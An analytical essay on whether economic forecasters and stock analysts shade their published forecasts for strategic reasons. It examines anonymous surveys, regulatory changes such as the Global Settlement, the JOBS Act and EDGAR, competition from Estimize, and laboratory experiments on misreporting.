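Firms outside the securities business can also gain from the outcomes they forecast. Ito (1990), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, studied a survey in which the Japan Center for International Finance asked 44 institutions, twice a month for two years, to predict the yen-dollar exchange rate. Exporters, who earn more yen from foreign sales when the yen is weak, predicted a weaker yen than the other institutions did. Importers, who pay less for foreign goods when the yen is strong, predicted a stronger one.

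Ito called these "wishful expectations", and the name is probably apt. One answer among 44 could hardly move the average forecast, let alone the exchange rate, so an exporter had little to gain from misreporting its forecast. Caution doesn't explain the pattern either, because a cautious exporter would plan for a strong yen. A forecast that suits an employer can still be honest. These forecasters may have sincerely believed what suited their firms, perhaps because they worked with colleagues who hoped for the same thing.

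Laster and colleagues found no such bias in the *Blue Chip* growth forecasts, but firms that all gain from strong growth could all be too optimistic about it. The average forecast would then be too high, whereas the average in the *Business Week* survey was too low.

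## Forecasts with and without the forecaster's name

Sincere beliefs could explain much of the evidence on economists and analysts, because researchers seldom see what the same person would have published without the reward. Anonymous surveys offer one way to find out, since a forecaster who exaggerates to get her name in the newspaper gains nothing by it when her name is withheld.

In the growth example, the forecaster who expects 3% but publishes 3.24% to win a contest should report 3% in an anonymous survey, where she couldn't win the prize. An overconfident colleague who actually expects 3.24% would report 3.24% whether or not the survey was anonymous.

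Comparing named and anonymous forecasts should help detect herding too. Croushore (2010), in *Philadelphia Fed Forecasting Surveys*, suggests that some economists in a named survey might move toward the consensus for fear of looking out of the mainstream, while others might stand out to get attention. He argues that the SPF avoids both problems by keeping its forecasters anonymous.

This reasoning assumes that people are honest when nobody can identify them. But an anonymous forecaster may have nothing to gain from any number, honest or distorted, and Marinovic and colleagues concede that their theory makes no prediction for this case. Forecasters do have some reason to be accurate, because anonymous surveys typically keep panelists whose long-term record is satisfactory.

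The comparison also assumes that similar people answered the same question at the same time in both surveys. SPF panelists receive their questionnaire just after the first official estimate of the previous quarter's growth and have about ten days to reply. *Business Week* published its forecasts at the end of the year. An economist could give the two surveys different numbers only because she had seen new data in between.

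### The age effect in an anonymous survey

Lamont argued that the economists in *Business Week* grew bolder with experience because they were managing their reputations. If so, the effect should be weaker or absent when forecasts are published without names. Stark tested this on the SPF in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, and his results contradicted Lamont's. Stark suggested that a methodological difference between the two surveys pointed to a more general theory of forecasting that would explain both results. Croushore contrasts the two studies to support his argument for anonymity.

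The other surveys in which economists have looked for the same effect make the contrast less persuasive. One of them, the Livingston survey, is also anonymous.

| Survey | Names published? | Did forecasters become bolder with experience? |
|---|---|---|
| *Business Week* | Yes | Yes, but mostly those who founded firms |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Yes | No, they moved slightly closer to the average |
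| SPF | No | No |
| Livingston (unemployment) | No | No |

The age effect is absent from both anonymous surveys, but also from the *Journal*'s, which prints every name. It appears only in *Business Week*'s survey, which includes eleven founders. A panel with few founders might show no age effect whether or not it published names. To test whether publishing names matters, a researcher would need to follow the same founders in a named survey and an anonymous one.

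### Wider disagreement without names

Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts varied more widely in the anonymous SPF than in a survey that names its forecasters, which they call the Business Economic Outlook (apparently the *Business Week* forecasts they analyse in the same chapter). They suggest that SPF panelists might be exaggerating more than named forecasters, but say this needs more careful investigation.

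The growth example shows why this result is awkward. When everyone's evidence is equally precise, the standard deviation of the forecasts in a single year is the weight forecasters put on their private evidence times the standard deviation of the error in that evidence, which is one percentage point here. The standard deviation of the forecasts is therefore 0.50 points if everyone is honest, 0.62 if everyone exaggerates to win a contest, and 0.37 if everyone herds with a weight of 0.366.

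If forecasters exaggerated when named and were honest when anonymous, the SPF should have had the narrower spread. We would expect its wider spread if named forecasters herded. But Marinovic and colleagues estimate from *Business Week* forecasts that named forecasters exaggerate. Their two findings therefore conflict if SPF panelists are honest and otherwise similar to the economists in *Business Week*.

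The panelists may not be similar. They could have more varied models or noisier information, and some may take less care over a forecast that nobody will attribute to them. The SPF is known for extreme outliers, and a few careless entries can make forecasters look more divided than they are. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) follows the common practice of discarding any forecast more than five interquartile ranges from the median, where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the forecasts.

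### The same number for both surveys

A more serious problem is that the anonymous forecasts may not be separate forecasts. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that economists often seem to send anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for publication. Marinovic and colleagues give two possible reasons. Preparing a second forecast takes effort and brings no reward, and a forecaster who submitted a different number might worry that the survey's editor would realise her public forecast was strategic.

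Gemmi and Valchev report direct evidence that SPF panelists give the SPF the same forecast they give the named surveys they take part in, and they attribute this to convenience. If so, any exaggeration or herding in the public forecast also appears unchanged in the anonymous one.

If forecasters copied their published numbers into the anonymous survey, a comparison of the two surveys could miss a strategic bias. Suppose that every forecaster whose evidence points to 4% has an honest forecast of 3% but publishes 3.24% under her own name. If three quarters of them copy the 3.24% into the anonymous survey and the rest report 3%, the anonymous forecasts will average 3.18%. The surveys will differ by only 0.06 points, although everyone has exaggerated by 0.24 points in public. If all of them copied, the surveys would not differ at all.

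Similar forecasts in named and anonymous surveys are therefore poor evidence that named forecasters are honest. Copying also makes it harder to attribute the wider spread in the SPF to anonymity, since people who send the same number to both surveys can't be exaggerating more in one. Differences in membership or timing, or errors in the data, would be more likely causes. Anonymous surveys of AI experts could have the same weakness if respondents repeat a probability they have already announced.

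Marinovic and colleagues propose testing for this by matching individuals across surveys. Researchers know who belongs to the SPF panel, so they could take the forecasts a member published elsewhere and look for the same numbers in the SPF file. Marinovic and colleagues also suggest running a single regression on everyone who belongs to both surveys, which would avoid comparing different people. However, a successful match would weaken the anonymity, because an economist who gives both surveys identical forecasts for growth, inflation and unemployment may be easy to identify.

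### Contrarians without an audience

Some economists in the *Journal*'s survey consistently forecast higher or lower than their colleagues, as the Rolodex hypothesis predicts for people who want reporters to call them. If publicity were the only reason to do this, few forecasters should do it in an anonymous survey.

In *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, Clements (2022) studied the 50 people who gave the most forecasts in the 107 Surveys of Professional Forecasters (SPF) between late 1990 and mid-2017. They gave an average of 55 forecasts each for every variable and horizon he used, and the most frequent respondent gave 98.

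Clements's measure of disagreement combined forecasts of economic output, consumption and investment, which tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the consensus expects all three to grow faster than usual. A forecaster who expects even faster growth in all three disagrees only about the size of the boom. One who expects consumption to surge while investment collapses also disagrees about how the economy works, so she scores as further from the consensus. Clements also adjusted for how unsettled the economy was, because panelists joined and left at different times and some had served in calmer years than others.

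Some panelists were persistently further from the consensus than others. Clements then asked whether they were simply misusing their information. For each person, he estimated the relationship between past forecasts and what later happened:

outcome = δ₀ + δ × forecast + error

A forecaster who uses her information efficiently has a δ₀ of zero and a δ of one. For other forecasters, Clements used the estimates of δ₀ and δ to correct the next forecast, relying only on results the forecaster could have known at the time.

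In the growth example, this procedure would undo the exaggeration. For a forecaster who gives her evidence a weight of 0.618 instead of 0.5, δ is 0.809 and δ₀ is 0.382. If she publishes 3.24%, the corrected forecast is 0.382 plus 0.809 times 3.24, which is 3%. The correction doesn't depend on why she published 3.24%, so it removes a steady exaggeration whether the cause is strategy or overconfidence.

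Clements found that the differences in contrarianism persisted after the correction, so inefficiency could not fully explain them. The differences in accuracy became much weaker. Some panelists were apparently less accurate because they made poor use of what they knew, but the contrarians mostly seem to have had different information or different ideas about the economy.

A persistent contrarian in a named survey may therefore be sincere too. Clements's result doesn't rule out a publicity motive, because panelists may be copying their own public forecasts, which they shaded to get attention. But the correction should have removed any shading that followed a constant rule, leaving only shading whose rule changed over time or whose effect was too small to estimate from a few dozen forecasts.

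### Forecasts made inside the Federal Reserve

An economist who forecasts only for her own institution has no public version to copy. The Federal Reserve's staff produce such forecasts in the Greenbook, a set of projections that the bank uses to decide monetary policy and releases five years later. The Greenbook covers the same variables as the SPF.

Gemmi and Valchev's main finding is that SPF panelists give too little weight to news that everyone shares and too much to their other information, as people trying to stand out would. If competition for attention caused this pattern, the staff's projections shouldn't show it. As a check, Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on the Greenbook and found no sign that the staff reacted too strongly or too weakly to any kind of information.

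This setting has an advantage over an anonymous survey. The staff have less reason to stand out, because they can't gain fame from next week's newspaper. They still have a reason to be careful, because their readers know where the forecast came from and will make worse decisions if it is wrong.

But the Greenbook also gives a single set of projections from one institution, while the SPF gives about 40 each quarter from people working separately. Staff economists who compare their evidence before agreeing on a number may correct one another's overconfidence, so teamwork could explain the result without any difference in incentives. A single series also contains far fewer forecasts, which makes a modest bias harder to detect. And central bank forecasters may have other motives, such as a wish to support their superiors' policy, that this test wasn't designed to find.

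### Stock analysts who lost their names

A better comparison would follow the same kind of forecaster before and after names were removed. Thomson Reuters, which ran the I/B/E/S database, made this possible by making some analysts anonymous and leaving others identifiable.

In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin treats the switch as a natural experiment. Lin finds that anonymous analysts' earnings forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate after the switch, relative to those of analysts who remained identifiable. Investors were also better informed about the companies that many anonymous analysts covered.

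Sincere optimism doesn't easily explain the change. An analyst who believed a company would earn $2.20 a share would have no reason to lower her forecast to $2.10 because a database had stopped identifying her. The selection objection, that companies hire the banks whose analysts already like them, also doesn't explain why optimism fell when the names disappeared.

The improvement in accuracy also bears on Lim's theory that analysts publish optimistic forecasts in return for information from managers. Managers can't reward an analyst for a favourable forecast if they don't know she made it. If anonymity had ended such a valuable exchange, analysts should have lost information and become less accurate. They became more accurate instead, although managers may still have recognised some of them from other sources.

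Lin concludes that anonymous analysts were under less pressure from their brokerages to please clients. But an analyst's employer still knows what she publishes, so anonymity can relieve this pressure only indirectly. Perhaps the brokerage had less reason to demand a favourable forecast once the company couldn't tell whom to credit for it.

This would fit the further findings that the effects were stronger for analysts whose brokerages had no existing investment-banking relationship with the company, and for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources. A company that already uses a bank can ask what its analyst thinks, so removing her name from a database may make little difference. Without that relationship, the published forecast may be the brokerage's main way to win the company's goodwill.

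### Who became anonymous

Thomson Reuters may not have chosen the anonymous analysts at random, which would weaken the natural experiment. *Selective Information Channels for Investment Research* (2018) describes contracts between Thomson Reuters and individual brokerages that could specify whether readers could identify the analysts, which clients could see the forecasts, and when.

A brokerage may therefore have chosen anonymity as part of a wider change in how it sold research. If it decided to earn more from investors who pay directly for good forecasts, and less from trading commissions and banking, it might both tell its analysts to stop inflating their forecasts and hide their names from ordinary subscribers. Optimism would then fall even if anonymity had no effect. Comparing the change in these analysts' forecasts with the change in identifiable analysts' forecasts removes permanent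 differences between the groups, but not the effect of a new policy that began together with the anonymity. The stronger effect among analysts who were hard to identify is some evidence against this explanation, because a general change of policy should have affected their more recognisable colleagues as well.

Law (2023), in *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)*, examined how far anonymity had spread in the database. A notice in October 2018 announced that the data would no longer identify 88 brokerages and their analysts. Law found that the change had already started by January 2017 and also affected brokerages outside the announced 88. At its peak in August 2021, anonymity covered 21.06% of annual earnings forecasts for companies outside the United States, but only 0.96% of those for American companies.

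If Lin studied this switch, the evidence would come mainly from outside the United States, while most research on analysts' conflicts of interest concerns American companies. Any comparison of foreign companies' anonymous analysts with American companies' named ones would also pick up other changes that differed between those markets. A researcher who relied on the announced date would count 21 months in which some forecasts were already anonymous as part of the period before the switch, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

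The anonymity was also incomplete. The database's separate file of buy and sell recommendations still named most analysts, and by comparing the two files Law could identify the analyst behind about 55.7% of the anonymous forecasts on average. A determined subscriber might have done the same, so the measured effect may understate that of full anonymity, though few would have gone to this trouble.

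Law's results are reassuring about the older research on analysts' careers, which depends on following the same person for years. Hidden codes affect fewer than 0.2% of the annual forecasts for American companies since 1990. Law also found no sign of the mass reassignment of codes that some researchers had feared.

### Credit, blame and effort

In a 1993 introduction to the SPF, which Marinovic and colleagues quote, Croushore wrote that anonymity let panelists take an extreme position without feeling pressure to conform. But it also meant they could not claim credit for doing well or be held accountable for doing badly. He added that some economists thought this lack of accountability might make the forecasts less accurate.

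In the growth example, anonymity could raise a forecaster's error much more than it could lower it. If it stops her from exaggerating and she works just as hard, her typical error falls only from 0.73 to 0.71 percentage points. If she stops collecting private evidence and reports the public estimate of 2% every year, her typical error rises to 1 percentage point. Her forecast is then honest, since 2% is her best estimate, but it is less useful than the exaggerated one.

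Comparing the accuracy of named and anonymous forecasts can't separate anonymity's effect on honesty from its effect on effort. Anonymous forecasts could be less accurate even if named forecasters distort theirs, because the loss of effort might outweigh the gain in honesty.

Publishing more information with a forecast can sometimes reduce bias without reducing effort. *Selective Information Channels for Investment Research* compared earnings forecasts for 140 companies from 2000 to 2011. Forecasts that brokerages distributed with full research reports, through a premium service, were less biased and more accurate than those in I/B/E/S. The study argues that a report makes an inflated forecast harder to defend, because a careful investor can see whether the reasoning supports the number. It can't fully rule out that analysts learn more about a company by writing the report. That would most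 obviously explain the greater accuracy, but it could also explain the smaller bias if some of the optimism was sincere.

SPF panelists, at least, still seem to try to forecast well. Gemmi and Valchev cite evidence that the survey's average forecast is very hard to beat with statistical models. This may be because many panelists submit forecasts they had already prepared for clients and newspapers, who know their names. If so, the anonymous survey benefits from the effort that public attention encourages, but also contains the distortions that attention causes.

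## What happened when rules, competition or disclosure changed

Companies choose their banks and analysts choose their employers, so affiliated and unaffiliated analysts may hold different beliefs from the start. Researchers get better evidence when an outsider, such as a regulator or a new competitor, changes analysts' incentives for reasons unrelated to the analysts' views of a company. If forecasts then change, and the event neither gave analysts new information nor changed which of them were publishing, some analysts were probably shading their forecasts before or after the event.

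Most of these studies use *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in forecasts for companies affected by an event and subtracts the change over the same period for similar companies that weren't affected. The result is the event's effect if forecasts for both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### Losing a rival

When two brokerages merge, they often have two analysts covering the same company and keep only one. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) studied 15 such mergers between 1984 and 2005, which affected 948 companies that both brokerages had covered. It compared forecasts from the year before each merger with forecasts from the year after.

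Competition could reduce optimism because a company that wants to suppress bad news has to keep every analyst happy. The more analysts cover the company, the more likely one of them is to be independent, and the first to report the bad news can become famous. Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at a lower-tier brokerage who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and others reported the same bad news after she did. But competition could also increase bias if investors prefer analysts who tell them what they already believe.

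The affected companies lost about one analyst each, and the average forecast of their annual earnings became more optimistic by 0.13% of the share price. The increase is small compared with the usual optimism of about 2.8%, but it was much larger for companies with few analysts.

| Analysts covering the company before the merger | Increase in optimism, as a share of the share price | Increase for a $50 share |
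|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78% | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17% | 8.5 cents |
| More than 20 | 0.03% (not statistically significant) | 1.5 cents |

The mergers reduced the risk that a rival would expose an optimistic analyst, but didn't change what managers or bankers would give her for being optimistic. The increase in optimism was almost as large, at 0.11%, when Hong and Kacperczyk excluded everyone who worked for the merging brokerages, so it didn't come from analysts competing to keep their jobs after a merger. The companies' actual earnings didn't change.

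The mergers also removed a source of information, so an honest analyst who used to read a pessimistic colleague's reports might become more optimistic after that colleague left. But Hong and Kacperczyk found no sign that the merging brokerages had mainly dismissed their less optimistic analysts. Losing a typical colleague's information should make the remaining forecasts less accurate, but not systematically higher.

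### Competition from a crowd

Estimize is an open website that collects earnings forecasts from many contributors and shows them beside Wall Street analysts' forecasts. In *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2018) studied companies that first appeared on the site in 2012.

Nearly all forecasts on Estimize are for the next quarter, a horizon at which analysts tend to forecast too low. In 2009–2011, earnings at the companies that later joined Estimize exceeded the analysts' consensus by 0.14% of the share price on average. In 2013–2015, they exceeded it by only 0.04%, a fall of 0.10 percentage points. At similar companies that weren't on the site, the gap grew by 0.03 points. The estimated effect of Estimize is therefore to reduce the gap by 0.13 points, nearly as much as the original bias.

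Managers still wanted low forecasts, but investors could now compare an analyst's forecast with a nearly unbiased one. Analysts didn't improve more when they had current forecasts from Estimize, which suggests that they weren't simply learning from the crowd. The bias fell most at companies where more of the analysts had close ties to managers, for example because their brokerage was affiliated with the company or had hosted it at a conference.

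Contributors chose which companies to forecast, so the companies on the site weren't a random sample. Jame and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between the two groups in the 12 quarters before Estimize coverage began. Analysts' longer-term forecasts and recommendations didn't become less optimistic afterwards, though they might have if analysts had simply become more honest about these companies.

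Even so, the analysts may not have been deliberately misreporting. Jame and colleagues mention motivated reasoning, the psychological theory that people believe what suits them as long as they can justify it to a neutral observer. A credible rival forecast makes a convenient belief harder to justify, so it could correct sincere bias as well as strategic bias.

Investors who bet against a company can put similar pressure on analysts. Ke, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Do investors affect financial analysts' behavior?*, found that forecasts became less biased and more accurate when a rule change made it easier to sell shares short (to bet that their price will fall). They attribute this partly to pressure on analysts and partly to share prices reflecting information sooner, which could also have helped honest analysts.

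### Separating research from banking

After the internet boom ended, American regulators tried to change analysts' incentives. New rules in 2002 and a legal settlement in 2003, known as the Global Settlement, restricted investment bankers' influence over research. *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes the main changes: senior managers had to set research budgets without input from bankers, bankers could no longer judge analysts' work or set their pay, and analysts could no longer take part in winning banking business. Ten large banks also paid $1.435 billion in penalties and fines under the settlement, and two more banks joined it in 2004.

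These reforms targeted the partisan motive that came from banking. Brokerages could still earn trading commissions from optimistic research, and analysts still wanted access to managers.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) reports that after the rules changed, optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common. But many brokerages also replaced their five-point rating scale with a three-point one, so an analyst might have changed a company's rating without changing her opinion of it. The rules also made brokerages publish the percentage of their recommendations in each category, which gave them a reason to issue more "sells" even if bankers had never influenced their research.

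It is hard to say which part of the reforms mattered. Share prices had recently crashed, which could have made honest analysts less optimistic, and a rule from 2000 had stopped companies from giving favoured analysts private information. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) partly addressed these problems by using the fact that the settlement covered only certain banks. *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) reports that Corwin and his co-authors found that analysts at the banks that settled became less optimistic, apparently because of the penalties and the damage to the banks' reputations, but found little evidence that the accompanying rules on analysts' conduct had a significant effect.

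If this is right, the banks responded more to being caught than to the separation of research from banking. The evidence is still consistent with strategic bias, since an honest analyst would learn nothing about a company's prospects from a fine. But it gives weaker support to the idea that the link between banking and pay caused the bias.

The reforms didn't eliminate biased research, according to the later studies that Jame and colleagues review. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, published about twenty years after the settlement, which found that analysts' top stock picks had improved for institutions but not for small investors.

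The reforms may also have driven away some of the best analysts. At one large bank, the median analyst's bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, adjusted for inflation. Li and colleagues studied investment-bank analysts whom *Institutional Investor* had ranked as stars. The share who left sell-side research each year rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards. Of those who left, 31.1% joined hedge funds and similar investors, up from 24.1%. Stars at firms with little or no banking business didn't become more likely to leave, which suggests the loss of banking bonuses was a cause.

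The star analysts who left had moved share prices more with their recommendations and forecast revisions than other analysts covering the same companies, so the industry may have lost useful information as well as bias. Their departure also means that a change in the average recommendation after 2003 reflects both who was making recommendations and how individual analysts behaved.

### Analysts return to share offerings

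In April 2012, the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act reversed part of the US reforms for companies with annual revenue below $1 billion that were going public. Analysts at the banks handling these offerings could again attend meetings where bankers pitched for the business. They could also join the bankers' investigations of the company and talk to potential investors before the sale. The restrictions on analysts' pay stayed in place.

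Dambra and colleagues measured how the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts of the same companies changed, and compared this with the change at companies too large for the new rules to cover. Relative to these comparison groups, affiliated analysts' first earnings forecasts became less accurate by 0.42% of the share price, or half a standard deviation, and more optimistic by a similar amount.

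Analysts who attend more meetings should learn more about a company, so their forecasts should have become more accurate if they were honest and used the information well. Dambra and colleagues argue that greater involvement made optimism more profitable, because an analyst could now share her optimism with large investors before the offering. That could raise the share price and win trading business afterwards.

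Share prices reacted less to the affiliated analysts' first reports after the Act, so investors seem to have partly discounted them. But they didn't discount them enough, since people who bought shares after those reports lost 3% to 4% on average by the company's next earnings announcement.

The JOBS Act also encouraged companies with more to hide from competitors to go public, and such companies may be harder to forecast. Comparing affiliated and unaffiliated analysts of the same companies removes much of this problem. Selection is harder to rule out, because a company that meets analysts before choosing its bank can pick the bank whose analyst likes it most. Dambra and colleagues' additional tests make this explanation unlikely. But an analyst who spends weeks with a company's managers and bankers may also come to share their enthusiasm, so the new rules may have caused honest mistakes.

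These results seem to conflict with Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller's finding that the earlier rules on analysts' conduct had little effect. The findings may differ because of what the researchers could measure, since regulators changed many rules at once in 2002 and 2003, while the JOBS Act mainly changed analysts' involvement and left their pay unchanged. The effect of the JOBS Act may also be specific to forecasts for small, young companies that have just sold shares.

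American regulators have since loosened another restriction on contact. In December 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to end what remained of the Global Settlement's restrictions (SEC, 2025), and Cook reports in *Time to Move On* that a court has approved the change. Banks under the settlement no longer need a chaperone for every communication between analysts and bankers. But the rules of FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerages, still stop bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay. Cook, who runs FINRA, argues that the settlement's restrictions hadn't prevented misconduct anyway, since analysts at several of these banks improperly sought business from a company planning a share offering in 2014. He is defending his own organisation's rules, but researchers can now test his argument by comparing these banks with others that never needed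 chaperones.

### Paying for research separately in Europe

European regulators changed a different incentive. Fund managers had traditionally paid for research through their trading commissions. Since 2018, the European Union's MiFID II directive has made research a separate purchase. Conflicts between research and banking were a key motivation for this part of the directive, according to Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*

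Charging for research should weaken analysts' incentive to encourage trading and strengthen their incentive to please whoever pays. If the paying clients want accuracy, forecasts should become less biased. But Dambra and colleagues, writing when the rules were still a proposal, noted that analysts might respond by catering more to their highest-paying clients.

Comparing forecasts for European and American companies wouldn't isolate the effect of these rules, because the spread of anonymity that Law found in the I/B/E/S database happened around the same time and mostly outside the United States.

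### Making claims easier to check

The strongest evidence comes from company filings going online. Until the 1990s, an investor who wanted to check an analyst's claims against a company's filings had to visit one of three government reading rooms or pay a data supplier. One supplier would have charged $145 in page fees for Ford's annual report for 1994.

The SEC moved companies to an electronic filing system, EDGAR, in ten waves between 1993 and 1996. Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng report that the SEC assigned companies to waves at random, apart from taking their size into account. From January 1994, anyone could read the electronic filings online for free. The researchers matched 2,158 companies whose filings had gone online with the same number of similar companies whose filings weren't yet online.

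| Outcome | Change after filings went online |
|---|---|
| Optimism of next-quarter earnings forecasts | −51% |
| Size of errors in next-quarter forecasts | −24% |
| Boldness of next-quarter forecasts | −20% |
| Boldness of annual forecasts | −22% |
| Number of analysts covering the company | −7% |

Companies and analysts didn't choose when the filings went online, so the selection objection is weak here. Chang and colleagues also found the changes when they followed the same analyst's forecasts for the same company over time. An analyst who covered companies in both groups became less optimistic about those whose filings were online than about the others.

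Some analysts may have honestly corrected their forecasts after reading the free filings themselves. If so, the improvement should have been greatest at small brokerages, which were less likely to have been paying for the data. Chang and colleagues found no such pattern, and on some measures the large brokerages improved more. They also found no change in the companies' profitability or earnings reporting.

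Optimism and errors fell most among analysts with more reason to shade their forecasts or more to lose if investors caught them, such as star analysts and those at brokerages that mainly served small investors. Next-quarter optimism also fell more among affiliated analysts than unaffiliated ones, but the differences in accuracy and longer-term optimism weren't statistically significant. Some analysts may still have been sincere and corrected their views after hearing from clients who had read the filings.

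The fall in boldness is harder to interpret than the fall in optimism, because better public information can make even an honest forecaster less bold. If public information in the growth example becomes twice as precise, an honest forecaster should reduce the weight on her own evidence from a half to a third. Her typical distance from the consensus then falls from 0.71 to 0.41 percentage points, and her typical error falls from 0.71 to 0.58. Better public information doesn't explain the fall in optimism as easily, because an honest forecaster's errors should have averaged zero even before the change.

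The estimates may be too large for the typical company. The companies in the study had an average market value of about $199 million, compared with $861 million for all listed companies, and analysts probably have more freedom to mislead investors about small ones.

### Bias when the rewards stay the same

Analysts' bias fell when company filings became free online and when Estimize began competing with them, even though they could still gain as much from pleasing managers or bankers. The filings went online in the 1990s, when banks could still pay analysts for helping to win business. After the JOBS Act, optimism rose although the restrictions on pay hadn't changed. Bias therefore seems to depend on how easily others can expose it and how closely analysts work with people who benefit from it, as well as on how employers set analysts' pay.

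Checking forecasts had a narrower effect when it covered only one kind. Estimize, for example, offered few alternatives to analysts' recommendations and longer-term forecasts.

Some analysts also responded by publishing less. Those with a history of low forecasts became more likely to stop covering companies that appeared on Estimize, and companies whose filings went online also lost analysts. Greater scrutiny can therefore make the remaining forecasts more honest but leave investors with fewer of them. Hong and Kacperczyk's results suggest that losing an analyst matters most for companies that already had few.

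## Laboratory and field experiments

When a new rule or rival changed analysts' forecasts, researchers still had to infer what the analysts believed. In a laboratory, researchers can give a participant private evidence, calculate what she should conclude from it, and measure how far her report differs from that conclusion. They can also change her incentives without changing her evidence.

Field experiments offer less control. Researchers can decide what forecasters see of one another's work, but they don't know what else the forecasters know.

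### Reporting the colour of a ball

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested the reputation model, in which a forecaster wants to look well informed. In their game, a reporter plays the forecaster and an evaluator plays the client.

In each round, a computer picks one of two urns at random and draws a ball from it. Each ball has an outer shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The shell always matches the core in the informative urn, but its colour is unrelated to the core's in the uninformative urn. Neither player knows which urn the ball came from. The shell represents the forecaster's evidence, and the core represents the outcome.

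The reporter tells the evaluator the colour of the shell. The evaluator then sees the core and estimates the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns that probability in euros, minus a fixed fee, so an estimate of 60% earns her 60 cents before the fee. The researchers paid evaluators for accurate estimates.

Blue cores were always more common than orange ones, so an orange shell was evidence against the more likely core colour. Before each draw, the reporter chose either to report the shell's true colour or to say "blue" regardless, so she could misreport only an orange shell.

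Meloso and colleagues first varied how uncertain the outcome was by giving either six or eight of the ten balls in each urn a blue core. With six blue cores, nine of the 20 balls in the two urns have orange shells, and six of those have orange cores, so a reporter who sees an orange shell has a 67% chance of an orange core. A trusting evaluator gives her 67 cents if her report matches the core and nothing if it doesn't, so telling the truth earns her 44 cents on average and lying earns her 22. With eight blue cores, seven balls have orange shells, and three of those have orange cores. Telling the truth then earns her 29 cents on average, and lying earns her 38.

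The second factor was what evaluators believed about reporters. An evaluator who thinks everyone says "blue" regardless learns nothing from hearing it, and estimates 50% whatever the core is. A lie then earns 50 cents, more than the truth earns in either condition. With six blue cores, telling the truth therefore earns more than lying only if evaluators expect enough honesty. To control these beliefs, the researchers replaced the human evaluators with computers in some sessions.

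| Evaluator | Truthful plans, six blue cores | Truthful plans, eight blue cores |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49% | 37% |
| Computer that always believes the reporter | 65% | 34% |
| Computer that is unsure how many reporters are honest | 44% | 35% |
| Computer that starts unsure and learns from experience | 47% | 36% |

These figures, which Meloso and colleagues report for the second half of each session, support the model's two main predictions. Reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, whoever evaluated them. With six blue cores, they were also more honest when the evaluator always believed them.

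Overconfidence can't explain the lies, because a reporter who says "blue" after seeing an orange shell knows her report is false. Studies of published forecasts lack this kind of direct evidence of deliberate misreporting.

However, a lie about the shell isn't always a false forecast. With eight blue cores, a reporter who sees an orange shell should still think the core is probably blue. If she says "blue", she hides her evidence but names the outcome she expects, like the expert who has evidence of a recession but still thinks one is unlikely. With six blue cores, a reporter who sees an orange shell and says "blue" is naming a colour that she should think has only a 33% chance of being right.

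### Honest reporters and confused evaluators

Meloso and colleagues found some honesty where the theory predicted lying. More than a third of reporters' plans were truthful even when human evaluators judged them and eight cores were blue, although lying about an orange shell then earned about 10 cents more on average. About 30% of reporters were mostly honest in both conditions, 41% mostly lied in both, and only 15% clearly switched from honesty to lying as the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that some people dislike lying.

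The other surprise was that evaluators counted a wrong "blue" report more heavily against the quality of a reporter's evidence when eight cores were blue than when six were. They should have counted it less, because reporters lied more when eight were blue. After such a report, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average with eight blue cores and 35% with six. Someone who knew how often reporters lied would have said 44% and 40%, respectively.

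Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty. When eight cores in ten are blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is usually right, so she appears truthful. A client could make the same mistake about a forecaster who repeats the consensus while the economy behaves as everyone expected. Evaluators may also have been punishing people they suspected of lying, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

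The harsh treatment of wrong reports made lying less profitable. Meloso and colleagues therefore suggest that drawing attention to experts' past accuracy might make them more honest, provided the outcome is uncertain enough.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to professional forecasters. The participants were aged 18 to 30 and earned less than €40 on average for sessions of up to two and a half hours. In each round, lying changed a reporter's expected pay by less than 25 cents. She then saw the core and her payment, and could try again up to 63 times, whereas an economist forecasting next year's growth waits a year to learn the result. The computer also chose a new urn every round and paired reporters with evaluators at random, so nobody had a career to protect.

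Professionals may also feel less reluctant to misreport than the experiment's subjects did, because an economist who publishes 2.5% instead of 3% can tell herself she is being cautious, while calling an orange shell blue is plainly a lie. Evaluators always saw the core, so the experiment didn't test what people report when nobody will learn the outcome.

### Telling forecasters where they stand

*Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters* (2009) found strong evidence in a large survey that forecasters' own predictions tend to move with what they expect others to predict. But a forecaster who expects shares to rise may assume that her colleagues expect the same, so the link doesn't show that she is copying them. Researchers can test for an influence by giving only some forecasters information about their colleagues.

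*Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes an experiment in a monthly survey of German financial-market experts run by the research institute ZEW Mannheim. Participants forecast Germany's quarterly economic growth. The researchers tell a random subset what share of forecasters had previously given a lower forecast than theirs. They don't appear to have published any results yet.

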